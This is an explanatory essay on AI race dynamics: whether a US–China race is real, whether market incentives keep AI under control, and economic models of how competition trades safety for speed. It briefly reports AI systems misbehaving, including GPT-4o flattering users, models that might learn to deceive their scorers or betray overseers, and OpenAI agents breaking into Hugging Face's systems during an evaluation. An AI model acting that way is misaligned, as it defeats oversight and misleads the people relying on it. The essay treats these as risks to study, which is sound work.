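*Are you really in a race?* uses two cases from the nuclear age to warn against acting on a race before checking that it exists. The physicist Leo Szilárd urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did, but Germany never came close to having one. During the Cold War, when Daniel Ellsberg was an American nuclear planner, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. Good information about the rival would have been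 very valuable in both cases.

### Who gains from the race story?

Yi-Ling Liu's account of the race story in Transformer draws on a 2026 paper Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. The paper traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technology such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

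Companies have used the same argument against AI safety rules. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI later mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data. In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race argument "a critical asset for US AI firms".

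People who argue that countries are racing to build AI disagree about chip exports. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for tighter limits on them so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Because the race argument is used to support both restricting and selling chips, it gives a government little guidance, though almost any company that wants something from Washington can use it.

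None of this proves the story false, since a company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for research centres that shaped Biden's policy towards China. Interested parties' claims about Chinese intentions need evidence about China. Alexandr Wang, for example, was running Scale AI, which sold services to the Pentagon, when he told Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI.

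### What a race could lead to

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races to AGI could be overtaken by its rival, start a war or lose control of its AI.

At most one side can win a race, and it may not be the side that started it. If the United States speeds up to stay ahead, China may decide that it has to start racing too, and the United States could then lose.

The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles and aircraft, and tests of it are often misleading. Two governments could each believe they were ahead and could win a war. A government that believed it was falling behind might attack before its rival's lead became decisive. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly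 improving itself rapidly. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to launch their own weapons in a crisis.

A race makes loss of control more likely because safe AGI takes longer to build than unsafe AGI. Racing leaves less time to find out how to give AI the right goals, and draws money and people away from that work. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for rival countries to cooperate on safety research.

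More competitors increase the danger, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everybody. Suppose five developers independently assess whether a dangerous type of system is safe to build, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 41 per cent.

Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the risk of losing control, arguing that the United States should race because a healthy lead would give it time to slow down and make its AI safe at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues answer that this works only if China does not attack first and the US government chooses to use its lead to improve safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. The leader would also have to believe its lead was secure, and a government that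 suspects its rival of stealing its models may never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

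## Do developers' own interests lead them to keep AI under control?

A company has to sell its product, so it wants AI that it can control even if it has no secure lead over its rivals. People who expect AI to stay under control often rely on this motive. They argue that control is profitable and that developers can achieve it at an acceptable cost.

### Why control should pay

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that market forces will keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They also expect companies to hand over authority in stages. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

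Developers can also charge more for reliability. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" says Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this could work even if the developer isn't liable for accidents. When a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such errors. Competition between agencies adds to the pressure, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

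A serious accident can also ruin the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety helped cause two companies' failures in self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety.

The technical half of the argument is that AI should be easier to control than people. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, responds to an essay in which Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. A developer can inspect and adjust the numbers inside an AI system, choose what it sees and what its training rewards, and repeat an experiment as often as necessary, whereas an employer can't look inside an employee's brain or choose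 everything the employee sees. Sam Marks criticised Pope and Belrose's conclusions in a comment on Byrnes's essay, but accepts that developers have these advantages.

Developers can also spread the cost of control research over many copies of an AI system. Nobody would spend $100 million to make one employee perfectly reliable, but spending that much to make an AI system perfectly reliable costs only $100 per copy if the company runs a million copies. Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help people control the next one.

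The argument that self-interest leads developers to keep AI under control is serious, and it doesn't require them to care about anyone else. A company has an incentive to fix an agent that deletes its customers' files, for example. But the company could respond to every such incentive and still release a system with a dangerous fault nobody has seen.

### Failures that customers see, and failures that they don't

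OpenAI reacted quickly when an update made its model GPT-4o flatter its users. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". He promised some fixes within the day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) that upset customers put pressure on developers to fix such problems. But this pressure doesn't guarantee a good fix. When Adler later tested whether ChatGPT still flattered people, the results were "extremely weird".

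Customers can't complain about a fault that hasn't caused a problem yet. Suppose two AI systems each earn $10 billion a year. One is safe, and the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster. The dangerous system has a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. During those years it earns as much as the safe system, so the developer can't tell from its sales that anything is wrong.

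Developers also have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms have done, and the companies have arguably neglected safety. Harm from gradual delegation to AI would be similarly hard to trace to any one company. Managers may care even less about delayed harms than their companies do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety.

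Patients also can't judge a drug's safety by looking at it, yet drug companies compete intensely and seldom cut corners on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators, who require extensive testing before a drug goes on sale, and to legal liability, insurance and buyers who prefer medicines with a proven record. AI developers face much weaker versions of these pressures. Regulation also partly explains the self-driving example, since Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. A seller's self-interest protects people much better when someone else checks for hidden faults and can punish the seller for them.

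Hidden faults also weaken the technical argument. Marks worries that training rewards work that only looks good to the people scoring it, such as a program with a subtle flaw that makes it appear to work better. A more capable system might learn to deceive its scorers regularly, and could start suddenly once it was skilled enough to succeed. The developer would then be selling a deceptive system that scorers and customers both liked.

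Belrose replied to Byrnes that developers can cut an AI system's reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language or return it to an earlier state. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise call deception "a mere engineering problem", and say that developers already test for it and that AI can help them detect it. They may be right, but someone has to fund this work, and customers are unlikely to pay extra to remove a fault they don't know about.

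The hope that each generation of AI will help control the next has a similar weakness. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the discussion of Byrnes's essay, thinks this works if each generation can make the next one share its aims. It doesn't clearly work if people can only stop a misaligned system from causing a catastrophe, because that system might betray them once they give it work too difficult for them to check.

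### When the company gains and everyone else loses

Even a company that knows the risk exactly may take it, because most of the harm would fall on others. In a hypothetical example, releasing a new system early would earn a company an extra $50 billion but add a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs the company $1 trillion and everyone else $100 trillion. The company's expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so its expected net gain is $49 billion. The expected loss to society, including the company, is 0.1 per cent of $101 trillion, or $101 billion. Subtracting the company's $50 billion gain leaves society with an expected net loss of $51 billion.

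The company would wait only if the added risk were above 5 per cent, while society would want it to wait if the risk were above about 0.05 per cent. Between those levels, the company would go ahead against society's interest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the cause of this gap the "hazard externality", but counts only AI developers' losses. Counting everyone's losses makes the gap much wider, because the company in the example bears less than 1 per cent of the damage.

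Self-interest restrains the company when the risk is above 5 per cent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) similarly use a formal model to show that firms that care only about profit can restrain themselves when the danger is high, but race when it is low.

A company that underestimates a high risk loses this protection. If the true risk is 10 per cent, an early release costs the company $50 billion on average. But if it thinks the risk is 1 per cent, it expects to gain $40 billion and goes ahead. Even a company that cared about everyone's losses would release a system with a 0.1 per cent risk if it believed the risk was only 0.01 per cent, because it would expect society to gain about $40 billion.

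The company might argue that a rival would impose the same risk anyway. This argument holds if one release would replace the other, because the company would give up $50 billion by waiting and the world would still face a 0.1 per cent risk from the rival. The rival could argue the same, yet the world would be $51 billion better off if both waited. The argument fails if both companies are going to release systems and each system adds its own risk, because either company could then cut the total risk from almost 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by waiting.

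| Situation (invented numbers) | What the company expects | Expected effect on society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent risk, correctly estimated | $49 billion gain | $51 billion loss |
| 0.1 per cent risk, company believes 0.01 per cent | $49.9 billion gain | $51 billion loss |
| 10 per cent risk, company believes 1 per cent | $40 billion gain | About $10 trillion loss |
| A rival also releases, adding a separate 0.1 per cent risk | $49 billion gain | About $51 billion loss |
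| A rival would otherwise release instead, with the same risk and earnings | $50 billion gain | No change |

The example leaves out the benefit to customers, which could reverse the result. If having the system early were worth $60 billion more to customers than they paid for it, society would expect to gain $9 billion despite the risk. A company that delays a life-saving medicine also harms people who have no say in its decision. So the example shows that an early release can be very profitable for the company even when the expected harm to everyone else far outweighs the benefit, but it doesn't prove that companies always release AI too early.

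Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They write that knowing a careless company will eventually go out of business is little consolation if the company is powerful enough to destroy civilisation as it fails. They propose preventing any company from becoming that powerful.

### What safety costs

Making a system safer can require a developer to give up time, money or performance. Some safety work involves no overall sacrifice because it also improves the product. For example, training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers makes the answers less harmful and more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such work has been "instrumental" in making language models commercial products. They also list several methods of control that are less burdensome than having a person approve every action, such as giving an agent access only to the files it needs and making its actions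 reversible.

Looking for rare faults is harder to justify commercially. A developer that spends an extra three months testing may find nothing, and could lose customers to a less cautious rival in the meantime. The testing may still have been worthwhile because it gave people better reason to trust the system, but that benefit doesn't appear in the developer's sales.

Serving customers, safety research and research into more capable models all require the same chips, so a developer that uses more for one has less for the others. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that starts by giving customers 45 per cent of its computing power, safety research 5 per cent and research into more capable models 50 per cent. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with relatively more moved early on, lowers the chance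 of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the dangerous period. These percentages depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, but if they were roughly right, the benefit to society would far outweigh the loss. The developer would have less reason to make the change, because it would lose the sales while everyone shared the extra safety.

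Tsoy's model gives a rough idea of how much a firm might underspend on safety. Accidents become rarer as the firm collects more safety data, but each addition helps less than the last. The firm stops when more data would cost more than it saves. In a simple version of the model, doubling the data halves the accidents, and the most profitable amount of data is proportional to the square root of the harm the firm pays for. A firm that pays for only a quarter of the harm therefore collects half as much data as one that pays for all of it, and has twice as many accidents. The model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes, where the firm could pay for far less than a quarter of the harm.

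A developer may spend too little on fixing even the faults its customers care about. Suppose better training would cost $6 million and save ten customers $1 million each. If the developer can recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it would lose $1 million on the training and so doesn't do it, even though the developer and its customers would together be $4 million better off. Tsoy finds that, for this reason, the developer may invest too little even while its customers compete to be safe.

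The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a broader reason to expect developers to spend too little on safety. In other highly competitive industries, firms tend to neglect safety when a product is expensive to develop, cheap to supply and more valuable the more people use it. AI models fit that description. The report acknowledges that long-term concern for reputation could lead developers to spend more, and that researchers have not directly studied how much AI developers invest in safety.

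Safety work that also makes AI more capable is the easiest to fund, but it can speed up the arrival of the systems people worry about. Gan notes that outsiders have trouble telling the two kinds of research apart. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence that a developer is looking for hidden faults, and a promised budget is even weaker evidence. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence, but it later disbanded the team doing that work.

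### Can competition spread good practice?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that other companies can adopt them, and it also uses competition for staff. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

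Amodei cites Anthropic's safety framework, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous models, as evidence of the company's influence. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. But Adler notes that Meta took 17 months longer than Anthropic to publish a framework. Dubach adds in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused the change, since all the companies faced pressure from regulators. Amodei's account of recruitment is better evidence because it describes how the influence works, although he has an interest in the result.

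Recruits and customers can reward only the practices they know about. They can see whether a company has published a safety framework much more easily than whether its staff would delay a profitable release because of a worrying test result. The Race to the Top is therefore likely to spread visible practices faster than those that catch hidden faults. Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work could narrow that gap, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

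Adler's main objection is that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer is safe enough. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, for a total risk of 4.9 per cent. If four of them follow a good example and cut their risk to 0.1 per cent each, the total falls to 1.4 per cent, with most of the remaining risk coming from the fifth developer.

The Race to the Top also works best when the careful company is in the lead, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, Anthropic deserves credit for those choices, but they are evidence against relying on self-interest, because a company that cared only about profit would not have made them. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and now wants laws that would bind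 Anthropic's rivals as well.

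## When does competition between companies make them trade safety for speed?

Competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety only when getting ahead of rivals is worth a lot and cutting safety helps a company get ahead. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to work out how valuable a lead must be and how much cutting safety must help. The models can't predict what a real company will do, because the modelers chose most of the numbers, but they make it easier to see which assumptions lead to a race and which would prevent one.

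### A narrow lead over a hostile rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, every team suffers a disaster.

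A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know how capable they all are. The leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the leader chooses safety s, and the enmity is e. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It could instead cut its own safety until it wins. To make up for its lower capability, it would need a safety level just below s − Δ, so it could expect almost s − Δ. Cutting safety pays if

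s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without provoking the runner-up into overtaking it. It has no reason to choose a lower level, because it would win at Δ/e anyway and less safety would only make a disaster more likely. It therefore chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could expect a payoff of 0.1 by letting it win and almost 0.3 by overtaking it. Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity would let the leader double its safety to 0.5. At the original enmity, a lead of 0.8 would let the leader be completely safe. Aschenbrenner similarly hopes that a country with a healthy lead would use it to make AI safe, but in the model a leader has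 no other use for its lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
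| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about either team's capabilities have no reason to cut safety. If one lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, it now has an extra 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which cancels the gain. Once the teams can see each other's capabilities, they know when the race is close. In three races out of four, the lead is smaller than 1 and the leader has to cut its safety to stay in front. Those races end in disaster 56 per cent of the time.

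Knowing a rival's capability can sometimes reduce the risk. In the model, with an enmity of 0.2 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, two teams have a 72 per cent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, and a 35 per cent chance if each knows both. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability cuts its precautions whether or not the two are closely matched.

The weakest assumption is that, when teams can see each other, the slightest edge guarantees victory. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post about a similar two-player model, attributes the resulting race to unrealistic assumptions like this. Suppose two equal companies each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If one can raise its chance of winning to 60 per cent by cutting its safety from 100 to 90 per cent, its chance of winning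 safely rises from 50 to 54 per cent, so it benefits from the cut. But if the same cut would raise its chance of winning only to 52 per cent, its chance of winning safely falls to about 47 per cent, and it does better by staying safe. Whether a company benefits from cutting safety therefore depends heavily on how much speed it gains, and the model relies on an assumption about this, not a measurement.

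### Do more companies make the race more dangerous?

In the table, disaster is more likely with five teams than with two, whatever the teams know. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more companies, a larger share goes to speed.

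A simplified example shows how having more competitors could strengthen the incentive to trade safety for speed. Suppose an industry spends $50 billion on speed, and each company's chance of reaching AGI first equals its share of that spending. A monopolist is certain to be first, so spending more doesn't improve its chances. If there are two equal companies and one raises its spending by a tenth, from $25 billion to $27.5 billion, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent, a relative gain of about 5 per cent. If there are ten equal companies and one raises its spending by a tenth, from $5 billion to $5.5 billion, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent, a relative gain of about 9 per cent. If each company's safety budget had started out equal to its speed budget, and the extra money came from safety, both companies would have cut safety by a tenth, but the smaller one would have made the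 larger relative gain.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of companies passes a critical level, they may race even if they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

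In a hypothetical race between two companies, the first to build AGI earns $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs each company $200 billion. Even a company that was certain to win would expect to lose $20 billion, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if its rival is going ahead anyway, staying out means an expected loss of $80 billion. Joining the race gives it a 50 per cent chance of winning and reduces the expected loss to $50 billion. Joining is still the better choice if it makes the catastrophe somewhat more likely, as long as the risk stays below 52 per cent. If the rival reasons the same way, both companies race, and each has an expected loss of $50 billion that it would have avoided if neither had started.

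A company in this position could sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a rule that also restrained its rivals would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about AI companies' calls for industry-wide rules, which needn't be purely public-spirited.

In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe more likely when the number of companies is above the critical number, but less likely when it is below, because the companies can then do more safety work. Governments that limit companies' access to computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with only a few companies.

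An additional company does not necessarily add danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, models players who compete by pushing an unsafe activity further, knowing that they may all perish if it passes some unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. The model of a fixed pool of resources also fits the AI industry imperfectly, because a new company usually brings its own money.

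Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies release AI too early when the first to release gains a large advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But companies may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiment at the rival's expense. This is a good reason to wait if the product might fail in a limited way, but a much weaker one if the failure could destroy both companies.

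### When can two rivals restrain each other?

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment, instead of choosing a speed once. Each firm develops its AI at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold represents how capable AI can be without becoming dangerous, given what people have learned about safety so far. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed.

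Development is safe while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means developing at top speed regardless of the threshold, while pacing from the threshold means staying at it as it rises at speed g.

A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own AI improves at top speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival's AI does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together, at rate α − β if they race and g × (α − β) if they pace. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

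Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant, at λ a year. A profit stream that grows at a steady rate is worth today's annual profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. A constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate, because each year's profits are less likely to arrive. Starting level with each other at the threshold, each firm can therefore expect these multiples of its current annual profit:

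Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing together is at least as good for both firms as racing together when the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by going more slowly. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, this threshold is 0.1 a year.

This comparison shows which outcome both firms prefer, but each must also be willing to stick to it. If the hazard is below 0.1, pacing can't last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by speeding up, whatever its rival does. At 0.1 or above, pacing can be an equilibrium. For example, the firms might both pace as long as neither has sped up, and race forever once one does. So pacing happens to become sustainable at the same hazard at which the firms start to prefer it.

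Racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher hazard, (1 − g)α. Suppose the leader's rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the threshold for a while, it avoids the hazard λ during that time but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, so it slows down only if λ is above (1 − g)α. It would lose less if its rival slowed down too, because it would also avoid some of the damage from the rival's progress. A firm that is behind can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the more advanced AI.

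The table uses invented values of α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, which put the two cutoffs at 0.1 and 0.25.

| Hazard a year above the threshold | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39% | 6.7 years' profit | 5 years' profit | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 78% | 4 years' profit | 5 years' profit | Racing or pacing |
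| 0.30 | 95% | 2.5 years' profit | 5 years' profit | Pacing only |

The firms in the middle row both want to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Their expectations matter as much as the danger, so a credible promise or a well-timed public statement might be enough to change the outcome. Promises would not help in the top row, where the firms prefer to race despite a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, because they count only their own profits.

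Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1, and the firms in the top row could pace after all.

Pacing is harder if AI has already gone well past the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger from AI that already exists, so the firms would face the hazard without growing while they waited for safety to catch up. With the values in the middle row, two evenly matched firms would wait only if safety needed less than about a year to catch up. Two companies that would have restrained each other early might therefore not do so later, even though the hazard was the same.

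Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide new AI from each other until they deploy it. A firm could then race while its rival, unaware, kept pacing. The rival would start racing once it found out, but it couldn't catch up. With the values in the middle row, racing in secret benefits a firm if it can hide its progress for more than about 22 months. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, the threshold is only four months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the period of secrecy by working inside companies and reporting on their AI before its release.

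The model assumes that hidden AI is harmless until a firm deploys it. This is too optimistic, since companies already use AI internally for much of their research, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. If hidden AI is dangerous, secrecy not only makes cheating more tempting but also means that a disaster could come from a system that the rival didn't know existed.

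The safety threshold is also much simpler than any real one would be, because both firms can see it and it rises at the same speed however little they spend on safety. Real companies may disagree about whether they have passed the threshold, and the more optimistic company could break a pacing agreement while believing it was complying.

### How much would a common rule slow AI down?

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to quantify the gap between racing and coordination. In its model, three developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable throughout this period, devotes a fixed 5 per cent to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer ruins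 all three. Finishing sooner improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of everything the three have at stake. If it finishes a year before two rivals who tie, its chance of winning rises from 33 to 55 per cent.

Slowing down helps because people learn about safety over time. In the model, another year of ordinary safety work cuts the hazard from every later stage of AI by almost two-thirds. If people learned nothing, a delay would only expose them to danger for longer, and developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. So the case for delay depends heavily on how people would use the extra time.

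| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on more capable AI | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They still compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
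| A common rule may delay AI by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months are both judgements, taken from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend 50 per cent of their computing power on more capable AI, then set the strength of the competition for the prize so that they would choose that share.

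The gap between racing and the common rule is large because the two differ in when a developer would accept another month of delay. Under a common rule, delay doesn't change who wins. A month's delay only reduces the value of what developers have at stake by 0.25 per cent, because they discount later earnings at that monthly rate. They accept the delay if it improves their chance of survival by at least 0.25 per cent.

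A developer that slows down alone also loses some of its chance at the prize, which adds 2.5 per cent to its loss, for a total of 2.75 per cent. It gets only a third of the safety that all three would get by slowing down together. Its rivals get the same extra safety without giving anything up, which is the hazard externality. The developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would improve survival by about three times 2.75 per cent, or 8.3 per cent. That is 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

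The share of the danger due to competition for the prize depends on whether Gan removes that cause first or second. If speed first stops affecting who wins, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If each developer first starts counting all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the competition for the prize afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the benefit of slowing down needs three times as much benefit to make up for any loss, including the loss of its chance at the prize.

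Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction. That share falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75 per cent. So Gan's results are good evidence that both causes can matter, but poor evidence about which matters more.

### Restraint by one company, audits and open source

One developer can do little by itself in Gan's model. If it cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. The cautious developer also finishes about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent.

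Safety audits help more, but racing undoes part of the benefit. Gan considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. If the audits led every developer to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, AI would be safer and each developer would have less reason to hold back. Each would then raise its spending on more capable AI from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1 per cent. Gan finds that developers would also race faster if audits instead made safety research more productive, which would cancel between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement.

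Gan's model leaves out the money developers earn from customers along the way, so the developers in this example can spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety and 75 per cent on more capable AI, leaving none to serve customers. A real company that depends on that money to pay its bills couldn't do this, so Gan probably exaggerates how far developers would go to offset safer AI by racing harder.

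Gan finds that open source could slow developers to the pace of a common rule without anyone setting a limit. Suppose every developer had to immediately publish everything it learned about making AI more capable. No developer could get ahead, so moving faster wouldn't help it win the prize. Each discovery would also make every developer's AI more dangerous at once, so a developer would face the full effect of its own research on the danger and would choose the same pace as under the common rule.

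Real open-source releases fall well short of complete, immediate publication. A company that publishes six months late has a six-month lead, and a company that keeps some of its research private has a reason to race on that research. Foreign companies could also use the published findings, and they could get ahead if they didn't have to publish their own. The model also leaves out misuse, which complete publication would make easier. A leading company has little reason to give up its lead, so someone would have to force it to publish, which may be no easier than enforcing a limit on speed.

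Some of Gan's other assumptions affect the size of the results more than their direction. If a head start matters half as much for winning the prize, racing developers use 8 per cent of their computing power to build more capable AI, instead of 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 per cent. If it matters twice as much, they use 95 per cent and the chance rises to 81 per cent. In both cases, development is still slower and safer under a common rule. But Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists everywhere. If AI remained dangerous after that, the 6 per cent figure would be too low.

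### Where the models agree and disagree

In all four models, a company may sacrifice safety when speed wins it something that its rivals would otherwise get, even though a disaster would ruin it too. Companies in all four may also prefer a slower race if everyone slows down. The models differ on what happens when only one company slows down.

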